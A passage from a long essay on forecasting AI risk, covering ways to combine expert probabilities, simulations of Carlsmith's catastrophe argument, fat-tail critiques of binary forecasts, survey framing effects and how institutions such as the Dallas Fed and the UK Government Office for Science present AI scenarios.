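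A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the institute found a similar split. Ten superforecasters gave a median 8% chance, and eight experts a 20% chance, that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians nearly converged, at 18% and 20.5%. But for all four extreme events in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress did speed up threefold. With so few people, the medians could easily have come out differently. By 2026, superforecasters on the institute's larger panel were rating AI's likely importance almost exactly as experts did, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about harm.

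### Three ways to combine forecasts

The tournament's headline figures are medians, which hide how widely the answers on AI-caused extinction varied. Suppose we convert each participant's forecast for 2100 into a constant risk for each of the 78 years from 2023, and leave out the seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. The remaining 156 forecasts, from superforecasters and experts together, can be summarized as follows:

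| | Risk per year | Total if it lasted 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.0001% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.12% | 8.9% |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 37% |

The mean is about nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean of odds, so journalists could use the same answers to report that forecasters see a 9%, 1% or 0.4% chance of extinction.

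The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The *geometric mean of odds* for a group of *n* people is the *n*th root of the product of their odds, which is then converted back into a probability. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/891. The square root of that is about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

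*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when you have no idea which expert to trust. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and each is equally likely to be right, the event's probability is 5.5%. If one engineer thinks a dam has a 50% chance of failing this year and another thinks the chance is one in a billion, the average is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about one in 32,000. People who live below the dam should probably go by the average and leave, unless they have a good reason to distrust the first engineer.

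Supporters of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same answer whether a group combines its forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. If everybody learns something that is ten times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean of those odds. With the ordinary average, the order matters. The same news would move the two experts from 1% and 10% to 9.2% and 52.6%, which average 30.9%, but applying it to their earlier average of 5.5% gives 36.8%.

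The discrepancy disappears if the person doing the averaging also gives more weight to the expert whose forecast fitted the news better. The same correction can be made using the tournament's short-range questions. Someone who trusted superforecasters and experts equally in 2022 might now give the experts about 72% of the weight, because the experts assigned about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did to the AI progress that occurred. This would raise her average for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this modest increase may be too large, because short-range accuracy was not correlated with views of risk.

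The geometric mean has also done better than the mean and the median in large comparisons of past forecasts. This is a good reason to use it when a group of equally able people each know something different about an ordinary question. It is a less convincing reason for extinction, because there is no record of such forecasts to check. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, so the analyst has to decide what to do with the seven zeros before calculating it.

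The median shows what a typical superforecaster thinks, and a few careless answers barely change it, but it is a poor basis for calculating expected harm. If 49 of 100 advisers thought a disaster had a 30% chance and 51 thought it had a 0.1% chance, the median would be 0.1%, and a government that planned around it would be ignoring nearly half of its advisers. The mean is the best of the three summaries for expected harm, as long as the high answers come from credible people. In the study of sceptics and concerned experts, the estimates formed two clusters, so reporting both groups' final medians, with a weight for each, is more informative than reporting their average of about 10%.

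### "Dissolving" AI risk

People can also disagree about the separate steps of an argument, and multiplying the steps together then produces a skewed distribution of risks. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that also appeared online under the name Froolow, applies this idea to a well-known argument by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, all of which have to happen, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented and asked for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. The average answers were:

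- 97.2% that people will have strong incentives to build and use AGI;
- 72.8% that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive;
- 62.5% that nobody will deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task (the essay only covers AI that escapes control);
- 85.1% that AGI will meet situations that give it the power to do great damage;
- 57.0% that its power will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity;
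- 87.2% that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplied together, these give 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Bates gives as the best estimate.

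The results are skewed because one low answer can make the whole product small, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100%. Suppose that at each of the six steps, half of the respondents say 30% and half say 90%. The average at each step is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. A typical simulation draws three low answers and three high ones, for a risk of 0.3^3 × 0.9^3, or 2.0%. One simulation in 64 draws six high answers, for a risk of 53%. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the typical risk here, but the average over all simulations is still 4.7%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent.

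Critics therefore objected to the 1.6%. If a simulation shows many possible worlds, each with its own risk, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of those risks. Suppose a machine has either a 2% or a 40% chance of breaking, with equal probability. The average is 21%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 10.4%. An insurer that charged $10.40 for a policy paying $100 if the machine broke would lose more than $10 per policy on average. Bates concedes that the simple average is much higher than 1.6%, and that people could argue over which is the fairer betting figure, but considers the whole distribution more important than either number.

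Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilisations or none besides ours, the average would be five billion, yet an empty sky would not be surprising. The average misleads here because the average number of civilisations is a bad guide to the probability that there are any others. The analogy with AI is weaker than it looks, because each AI simulation already produces a probability of catastrophe, and averaging probabilities across equally likely cases gives another valid probability.

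The independent draws may also be unrealistic. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. If the same were true of the six steps, a simulation that mixed a worried person's answer with a calm person's would describe a view that hardly anyone held. If, in the example above, half of the respondents said 90% at every step and the other half said 30% at every step, the first half would see a 53% risk and the second half 0.07%. The average would rise from 4.7% to 26.6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a related conclusion about a different model, in which humanity is destroyed only if several layers of protection all fail. Because of how the layers depend on one another, the probability of disaster is higher than a first estimate might suggest.

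Some paths to catastrophe may also skip one of the six steps, and including them can only raise the total. Bates acknowledges this kind of limit and flaws in the survey, such as respondents understanding "alignment" differently.

It is also unclear what the simulated worlds represent. A 10% risk can be described as an even chance of a 1% risk and a 19% risk, or as a one-in-ten chance that disaster is already unavoidable. Splitting up the risk is useful when someone could find out which case is true or do something about it. Bates argues that funders should try to learn whether the risk in our world is high or low, and finds that the fifth step, whether AI's power would grow out of control, is among the most informative questions to investigate. Scenario writers can use the simulations to justify a calm base case and a few very dangerous ones, but not to justify planning for a 1.6% risk.

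### Whether a disaster happens and how bad it is

The tournament's headline questions about catastrophe all have yes-or-no answers. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish such "binary" questions from "vanilla" exposures, in which the gain or loss depends on how large an event is. Most things people care about, such as the cost of a war or a crash, are vanilla exposures, which are much more sensitive to extreme events and to errors in the forecaster's model.

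In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. This is consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1 point and a 30% chance of falling 10 points, because a bet on a fall then makes 2.3 points on average. A forecaster could have an excellent record of predicting whether markets will rise and still lose all her money by betting on those predictions.

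Taleb measures the difference by comparing two quantities. One is the total expected loss from events beyond some threshold. The other is the threshold multiplied by the chance of passing it, which is all that a yes-or-no forecast can supply. For a bell curve, the two are nearly equal if the threshold is high. Outcomes more than three standard deviations above the average, for instance, are only about 9% larger than the threshold on average. For a power law with a high threshold, the ratio settles at

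alpha / (alpha − 1),

which is 3 when alpha is 1.5 and 7.7 when it is 1.15. Taleb concludes that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" whose probability could stand in for its size. The two can even move in opposite directions. As *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* explains, making the tails fatter can lower the chance of a moderately large event while raising its expected consequences.

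This also affects how psychologists judge ordinary people, who often seem to overestimate the chance of rare dangers such as floods or tornadoes. Taleb suspects that people are taking the severity of the danger into account, as they would need to in real life, and that researchers are wrong to treat this as an error.

The tournament's catastrophe question counts the death of 11% of humanity and the death of 90% as the same event. Its extinction question recovers some of the missing information. A forecaster who held the superforecasters' median views would give catastrophe a 2.13% chance and extinction a 0.38% chance. Given only her chance of catastrophe, the share of humanity that she expected such events to kill by 2100 could be anywhere from 0.21% to 2.13%, depending on whether each catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity or almost everyone. Her chance of extinction raises the lower limit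 to 0.38% + 0.1 × 1.75%, or about 0.56%. This narrows the range from a factor of ten to a factor of about four, and more thresholds would narrow it further. The method works because deaths have an upper limit. For losses without one, such as money, no finite list of thresholds would be enough to limit the expected loss.

Taleb and colleagues later called the use of tournaments to assess tails a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was never meant for this. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored the original tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon, and they chose ones that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes". Superforecasters' skill was measured on questions like these. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect that skill to fade towards zero as events get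 rarer, although nobody knows how quickly. To assess tails, they would ask forecasters for whole probability distributions and use a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

Scoring rules cannot make up for a lack of events, however. Suppose there were 100 independent dangers like AI, each with the same probability of happening by 2100. The chance that none of them happened would be 68% if that probability were 0.38%, and about 5% if it were 3%. With 100 outcomes we could therefore begin to tell the two estimates apart, but AI gives us only one, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if that outcome were extinction.

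The organisers knew about these problems. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction, because feedback is slow and good short-range proxies are hard to find. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris afterwards that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the figures could be too high or too low. Members of the public, for example, gave far lower chances of extinction when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Karger still thinks the numbers are useful, because policy debates about AI already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and people can argue more clearly if they state how large they think it is.

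*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* does not object to forecasts of AI catastrophe as academic work, but questions whether a state may use them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks subjective estimates may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

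Tetlock and colleagues think that probabilities are hard to avoid. A government can't afford to prepare for every conceivable disaster, so it has to choose, and in choosing it implicitly judges which disasters are more likely. If it refused to judge, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a new technology. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic the following year from 1% to 10%. He would not have known from either figure how many people might die, but the increase could still have been a reason to act.

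## How wording and the choice of scenarios change the answers

A president can act on a rise from 1% to 10% only if both figures are reliable. The probability a person gives for an unlikely event can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects (changes in an answer caused by how the question is asked) and anchoring among the limits of expert surveys. Both can distort three-scenario forecasts when experts give the probabilities and when readers interpret them.

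### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. In it, 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. The public's median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

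Anchoring is one explanation. People who had just read about lightning and presidents may have looked for a number of similar size, while people who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Another explanation is that people are uncomfortable with very small numbers. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, and most people rarely read or write such a figure.

A third explanation is that many respondents had no number in mind. They may have wanted to say "possible, but very unlikely" and chosen whatever figure conveyed that. People usually use percentages for things like elections, where 5% is a small chance, and often use odds for lotteries, where a small chance is one in millions. If this explanation is right, neither median is the public's real estimate.

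The institute changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate these explanations. A better test would use two groups. One would see the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning, 0.00001% for the presidency). The other would see only ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in odds. If the examples cause the drop, only the first group should give tiny answers.

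Number formats matter much less for ordinary probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments by Susan Joslyn and her colleagues on weather forecasts. In one series, it made little difference whether the forecast gave a probability or a frequency, or whether its framing was positive or negative. It mattered much more whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. In another experiment, people understood probabilities better than frequencies, although earlier research had found the opposite. These effects are all far smaller than a factor of 750,000, so the problem probably lies mainly with very small probabilities.

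Median estimates of the chance of human extinction have also varied widely between surveys that used other methods. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on an online platform for paid tasks. The median chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, but the mean ranged only from 11% to 18%. Depending on the study, 11% to 18% of respondents gave a chance of 50% or more, and their answers alone added at least 5.5 to 9 percentage points to the mean.

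The mean is therefore stable partly because the difference between 0.00001% and 1% barely affects it. Its accuracy also depends on whether the people who said 50% meant it, and some may have meant "I don't know".

### Whether experts' answers move as much

After the public survey, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but the effect on the public's answers was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. If the AI experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor in the public survey, it would be 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

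The institute has said that finding better ways to ask about low probabilities is a priority. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested testing how well each forecaster handles small probabilities, then giving more weight to the forecasts of those who do it well. That would help if the problem is a lack of skill, but it would help less if people have no settled estimate to report.

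Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording on experts, but not the effect of number formats. Each AI researcher answered one of three questions about extinction, which asked about future AI advances in general, humans' inability to control advanced AI, or AI advances within the next 100 years. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

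The median answer was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different researchers answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. But people often find an event more believable when someone names a cause, and a written scenario always names causes. A vivid pessimistic scenario may therefore seem more probable to readers, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

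The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly changed version of the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event their mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band. The AI researchers' mean had been 16.2%. The audience had to choose a band, while the researchers could type any number. If the lowest band was as wide as the middle one, its midpoint would be 10%, twice the researchers' median. But this comparison can't show how much the bands mattered, because people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, the question contained an extra phrase about "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

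### The panel's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a question that used three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the panel's first monthly surveys, describes the scenarios. Karger and colleagues later used similar ones to ask about economic growth.

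Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected first that the slow scenario was too fast. Respondents could not choose anything slower, so Bouchard thought the scale pushed them towards faster progress. In the slow scenario, as in Karger and colleagues' version, AI could do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. It could also write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and produce a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label. Robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help.

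Bouchard's case relied partly on household robots. In a comment under a later post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, Bouchard cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who expected a reliable, general household robot only in mid-2032, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst, who expected one in about 2035. These forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear, because they concern more capable robots than the clumsy ones in the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 well below 0.1%. The programming part now looks far less demanding than that estimate suggests, since by late 2026 AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

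One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that "best" matched reality, so the slow option included all slower futures and the rapid option all faster ones. The question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities, and more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best matching" condition.

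This reply answers the charge that the scale had no room for sceptics, but it also means that the outer scenarios give little information about the tails, because a panellist who expects AI to stall gives the same answer as one who expects exactly the slow scenario. The descriptions may still have influenced people's answers. Someone who first reads that slow progress means competent assistants and hit songs may come to see these as the least that could happen.

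#### A share of panellists is not a probability

The second objection was that the institute had presented forecasts of panellists' choices as probabilities. Its report first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and its announcement gave the slow scenario 28%. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

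A version of titotal's example shows how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose it, because some people will judge progress differently. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%.

According to titotal, the institute scores answers by their squared error. If so, she should answer 36%, her mean, because the mean minimizes expected squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, she should give her median, 20%. Neither answer equals her 23% probability, and she doesn't expect a share of 36% in either case.

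Conversely, if an expert with the same expectations about the panel answered 23%, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23. If she expected only 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer would imply a probability of about 16%. Readers can't recover her probability without knowing how she expects the other panellists to answer.

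Probably few respondents did these calculations. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat the instruction at the end. One superforecaster admitted that he had given his own probability of each scenario. The institute's researchers also mixed up the versions. Their question asked for a share of panellists, a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose a scenario, and the main text described the probability of the scenario itself. Some answers are therefore probably shares and others probabilities, in unknown proportions.

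The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question by saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and so score and reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger added that an expert who stubbornly called progress rapid whatever happened could still usefully predict what his colleagues would say. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

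titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report, but argued that the institute should have asked for each expert's own probability as well. An expert who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel could give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random. With a direct question and a separate one about the panel, the institute could have scored the second and published the first.

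The criticism affects the probabilities of the scenarios much more than forecasts that assume a scenario. An economist can forecast growth under rapid progress without predicting anyone's vote. But readers need the probabilities to calculate a mean across scenarios.

### How categories pull probabilities towards equal shares

The number of scenarios can change the probabilities people assign to them, even when everyone understands the question. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that people dividing probability among several listed events start by giving each an equal share, called the *ignorance prior*, and then adjust the shares too little to match their beliefs. Their probabilities therefore depend on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

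Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies, with both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it appeared even among top decision analysts, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. Training in the method is therefore not enough to remove the bias. The studies did not use AI forecasts.

Ding and Feldman (2025) give a better idea of the size of the effect in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They used 603 American adults to repeat four earlier studies by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Participants saw one of two wordings of the same question. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, yes and no. The other estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which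 suggests seven, one for each day.

The last column below estimates how strongly answers are pulled towards equal shares. It is the gap between the two groups' medians divided by the gap between the two equal shares. If a person's answer is a weighted average of her belief and an equal share, this ratio is the weight on the equal share.

| Event | Median, two outcomes suggested (equal share 50%) | Median, many outcomes suggested | Equal share of the many | Implied weight on the equal share |
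|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| A sports result | 20% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| One of 30 shares rises most | 10% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| The hottest day is one of five of the seven days | 60% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| One of ten candidates gets a job | 70% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The effect for the shares was too small to distinguish from chance, and the sports result passed one statistical test but not another. The remaining effects were clear, though mostly smaller than in the original studies, whose participants were students. The job question is perhaps the most relevant to forecasting, because answers differed by 20 points even though participants had read part of a letter recommending the candidate. But the wording did not change behaviour in a choice between a safe payment and a larger, riskier one, where about 21% of one group and 24% of the other took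 the risk.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation. In its model, people estimate a probability by imagining a few examples of what might happen, counting how many fit each outcome, and combining the counts with an initial assumption that all the listed outcomes are equally likely. Suppose someone imagines seven futures, one of them bad, and the initial assumption counts as one extra example of each outcome. If the listed outcomes are "bad" and "not bad", the estimate for "bad" is (1 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 22%. If there are seven listed outcomes, one of them bad, it is (1 + 1) / (7 + 7), or 14%. With 70 imagined futures, ten of them bad, the two estimates would be 15% and 14%. People who know more have more examples to draw on, which would explain why the wording affects them less.

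A similar pull in AI forecasts would raise the weight of unlikely scenarios. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI disaster has a 2% chance, and that a tenth of her answer comes from equal shares. If disaster is one of three scenarios, she will say

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 33.3 = 5.1%.

If disaster is one of ten scenarios, a survey respondent will give it a 2.8% chance. If three of five scenarios are different disasters, she will give them a combined 7.8%. A survey writer could nearly triple her estimate of disaster without giving her any new information.

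The same correction applies to the economists who gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If a tenth of their answers came from equal shares across the scenarios, their underlying probability would be about 12%. In the earlier example, where rapid progress brought 20% growth, the mean forecast would then fall from 4.9% to 4.5%. A bias of about this strength may therefore change an expected value only modestly.

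AI researchers' answers about extinction suggest that, for about half of them, the pull toward giving each option an equal share has a weight of no more than a tenth. The equal share in a yes-or-no question is 50%, so a larger weight would push every answer above 5%, but half of the researchers who answered the general question said 5% or less. This assumes that each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and the researcher's own estimate. Researchers who gave high answers may have felt a stronger pull.

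Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the suggested categories also influence people's answers when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. When the suggested categories conflicted with the correct ones, some people widened their ranges to include the answers implied by both. A wide range can at least show that a person is unsure how to divide up the possibilities.

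A list can also mislead by leaving things out. Fox and Clemen connect their results with the "pruning bias", which psychologists found by showing people a diagram of possible causes of a failure. When the diagram omits some causes, people don't move enough of their probability to "other". A three-scenario forecast with no "other" category gives people no way to assign probability to the futures it omits.

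### What scenarios and graphs do to readers

Advocates of scenarios would object that scenarios are mainly meant to stretch the reader's imagination and don't need probabilities. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios stretch people's thinking by comparing the ranges they gave for uncertain quantities with and without scenarios. He found that scenarios could widen or narrow the ranges, depending on the scenarios used. The experiments did not concern AI.

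When outcomes are skewed, it makes sense that scenarios can either widen or narrow a reader's range. A person who has considered only ordinary growth may widen her range after reading a believable account of explosive growth. If she finds the account absurd, she may dismiss the upper tail and become more confident in the middle of her range. A moderate optimistic case can also narrow her range if she takes it as the limit of what could happen. When the distribution is heavy-tailed, a writer therefore has to choose between an outer case that readers will believe and one extreme enough to show the tail.

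A graph of the whole distribution avoids that choice, but people can misread it. Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, showed well-educated adults nine kinds of display and asked them for the mean of the quantity and the chance that it would fall in a given range. On a probability density curve, people tended to take the peak for the mean. A cumulative probability curve, which rises from 0% to 100%, badly misled some people about the mean when it was shown alone. People who half remembered a statistics course did no better. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended showing both curves, one above the other, with the mean marked on each. Their study did not use AI forecasts.

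In a symmetric bell curve, the peak and the mean are the same, so a reader who mistakes one for the other makes no error. For a lognormal with a median of 1 and a sigma of 1, the peak is at 0.37 and the mean is 1.65, about 4.5 times higher. With a sigma of 2, the mean is about 400 times as high as the peak. Drawing these distributions on a logarithmic scale moves the peak to the median, which reduces the reader's error to a factor of 1.65 for a sigma of 1 and 7.4 for a sigma of 2. The choice of scale can therefore affect the reader's estimate more than how carefully they read the graph.

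These results don't justify hiding uncertainty. In the weather experiments, calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often the events occur, improved people's decisions and increased their trust in the forecast. Even people who saw only a single predicted value had sensible ideas of how far off it might be. But they had seen thousands of weather forecasts and their outcomes, and no reader has comparable experience with forecasts of transformative AI.

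### The pull of the middle option

Research on shopping gives some support to McKinsey's rule of thumb that people pick the middle of three scenarios. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered 106 people two Minolta cameras, at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When another 115 people could also choose a third camera at about $470, the cheapest camera's share fell to 22% and the middle one's rose to 57%. If people had fixed preferences, adding an expensive camera could not have made the $240 one more popular.

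A shopper may choose the middle-priced camera as a compromise between quality and cost, but a reader of a forecast is supposed to work out what will happen. She might still treat the middle case as a compromise between two sets of experts, or assume that the author put the most likely outcome there. On the panel's question, the average expert expected about half of the panel to choose "moderate", but this could reflect a preference for the middle option, a real belief in moderate progress, or the demanding description of slow progress.

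Changing the set of scenarios would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show one group the panel's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and another group a set that replaces the slow scenario with one faster than rapid. The moderate scenario would then be the slowest of the three, and the rapid one would be in the middle. If people are drawn to the middle option, probability should shift from the moderate scenario to the rapid one. A third group could see the original set plus an option for no further progress, which would test Bouchard's complaint. The institute says it is testing framing effects within the panel, but the published disagreement so far rests on each side's reading of one version of the question.

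The experiments on readers leave a larger gap because they used cameras, weather and general-knowledge questions rather than AI forecasts. A direct test would show one skewed AI forecast to three groups of readers, the first as three evenly spaced cases, the second as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the third as those percentiles with the mean marked. Researchers would ask each group for the average outcome, the chances of going beyond the optimistic and pessimistic cases, and how much they would pay to insure against a loss. They could also test whether the group shown evenly spaced cases remembers the forecast better a week later, as defenders of the format would predict.

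## How AI, climate and central bank forecasters present uneven risks

Institutions that publish forecasts have had to choose a format without such a test. AI forecasters have mostly published scenarios with no probabilities attached. Climate scientists have argued since 2001 about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The Bank of England published full probability distributions, including their skew, for more than 25 years.

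### The Dallas Fed's four lines

In June 2025 Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an article about AI and living standards. Its chart shows US output per head since 1870 and continues it to 2050 along four lines. One line extends the trend of 1.9% growth a year, and in another AI raises growth to 2.1% for ten years. The other two assume a singularity, a point at which AI transforms the economy beyond anything in past data. In the "benign" version output per head rises without limit, and in the "extinction" version it falls to zero. Wynne and Derr gave no probabilities, but they wrote that little empirical evidence supported putting much weight on either extreme.

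According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark shared the chart, the *Financial Times* cited it and a Deutsche Bank strategist built a client note around it. Moneywise takes the chart as a sober warning to investors that AI will probably resemble earlier technologies. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey accepts the two ordinary lines but objects to the others as "simply stories with axes" that come from no model, regression or spreadsheet.

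Richey is right that the extreme lines are not estimates of anything, but the chart also leaves out important outcomes between those extremes. In its ordinary lines, an extra 0.2 points of growth a year for ten years leaves output per head about 2% above trend, which is roughly one year's normal growth. The chart therefore shows one future in which AI hardly matters and two in which its effect is overwhelming. Moneywise notes that Goldman Sachs had estimated AI would add between 0.3 and 3.0 points a year to productivity growth for a decade, with a middle estimate of 1.5. If growth in output per head rose by the same amounts, output per head would end the decade 16% above trend in Goldman's middle case and 34% above in its highest. Those outcomes would matter a great deal to a finance ministry, but the chart has no line for them. It also omits the possibility, raised by Jim Reid of Deutsche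 Bank, that AI is a "damp squib" and an investment bubble deflates.

The missing probabilities matter more here than they would for milder scenarios. A 2% chance of extinction would cancel the average gain from the 2.1% line, while a 0.1% chance would reduce it only slightly, and "not much weight" could describe either. Any chance of the benign line, however small, makes the average infinite. The two singularities, one going up and one going down, also look like a matched pair, but readers can't tell whether Wynne and Derr thought them equally likely.

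To its credit, the chart puts extinction in front of people who read about productivity, and it doesn't shrink the extremes to make them look respectable. But readers seem to want a middle. Moneywise's headline turned four lines into three futures: extinction, infinite wealth or "0.3% faster productivity growth". The no-AI trend had vanished, and the small AI boost had become the base case. (The 0.3 is Goldman's lowest figure and doesn't match the chart's step from 1.9% to 2.1%.)

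### Five British futures and five European ones

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK officials five scenarios for testing their policies. The scenarios fall along three trajectories for AI progress. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most of them if it continues, and beats experts at virtually all of them if it takes off.

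The Office built the first edition of the set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties, such as safety and global cooperation, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing those that contradicted themselves left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because job losses are now listed separately.

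The slower trajectories each have a milder and a harsher scenario. For example, security measures contain most harms in Slow Burn but struggle to in Open Frontier. The fastest trajectory has only one scenario, Take-Off, in which the economy grows strongly but many people lose their jobs and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) poses severe risks. No scenario shows a take-off that goes well. The scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the UK government because their purpose is to test such action, and the Office says that better futures are possible with the right intervention. A reader who missed this could easily conclude that officials consider a good take-off impossible.

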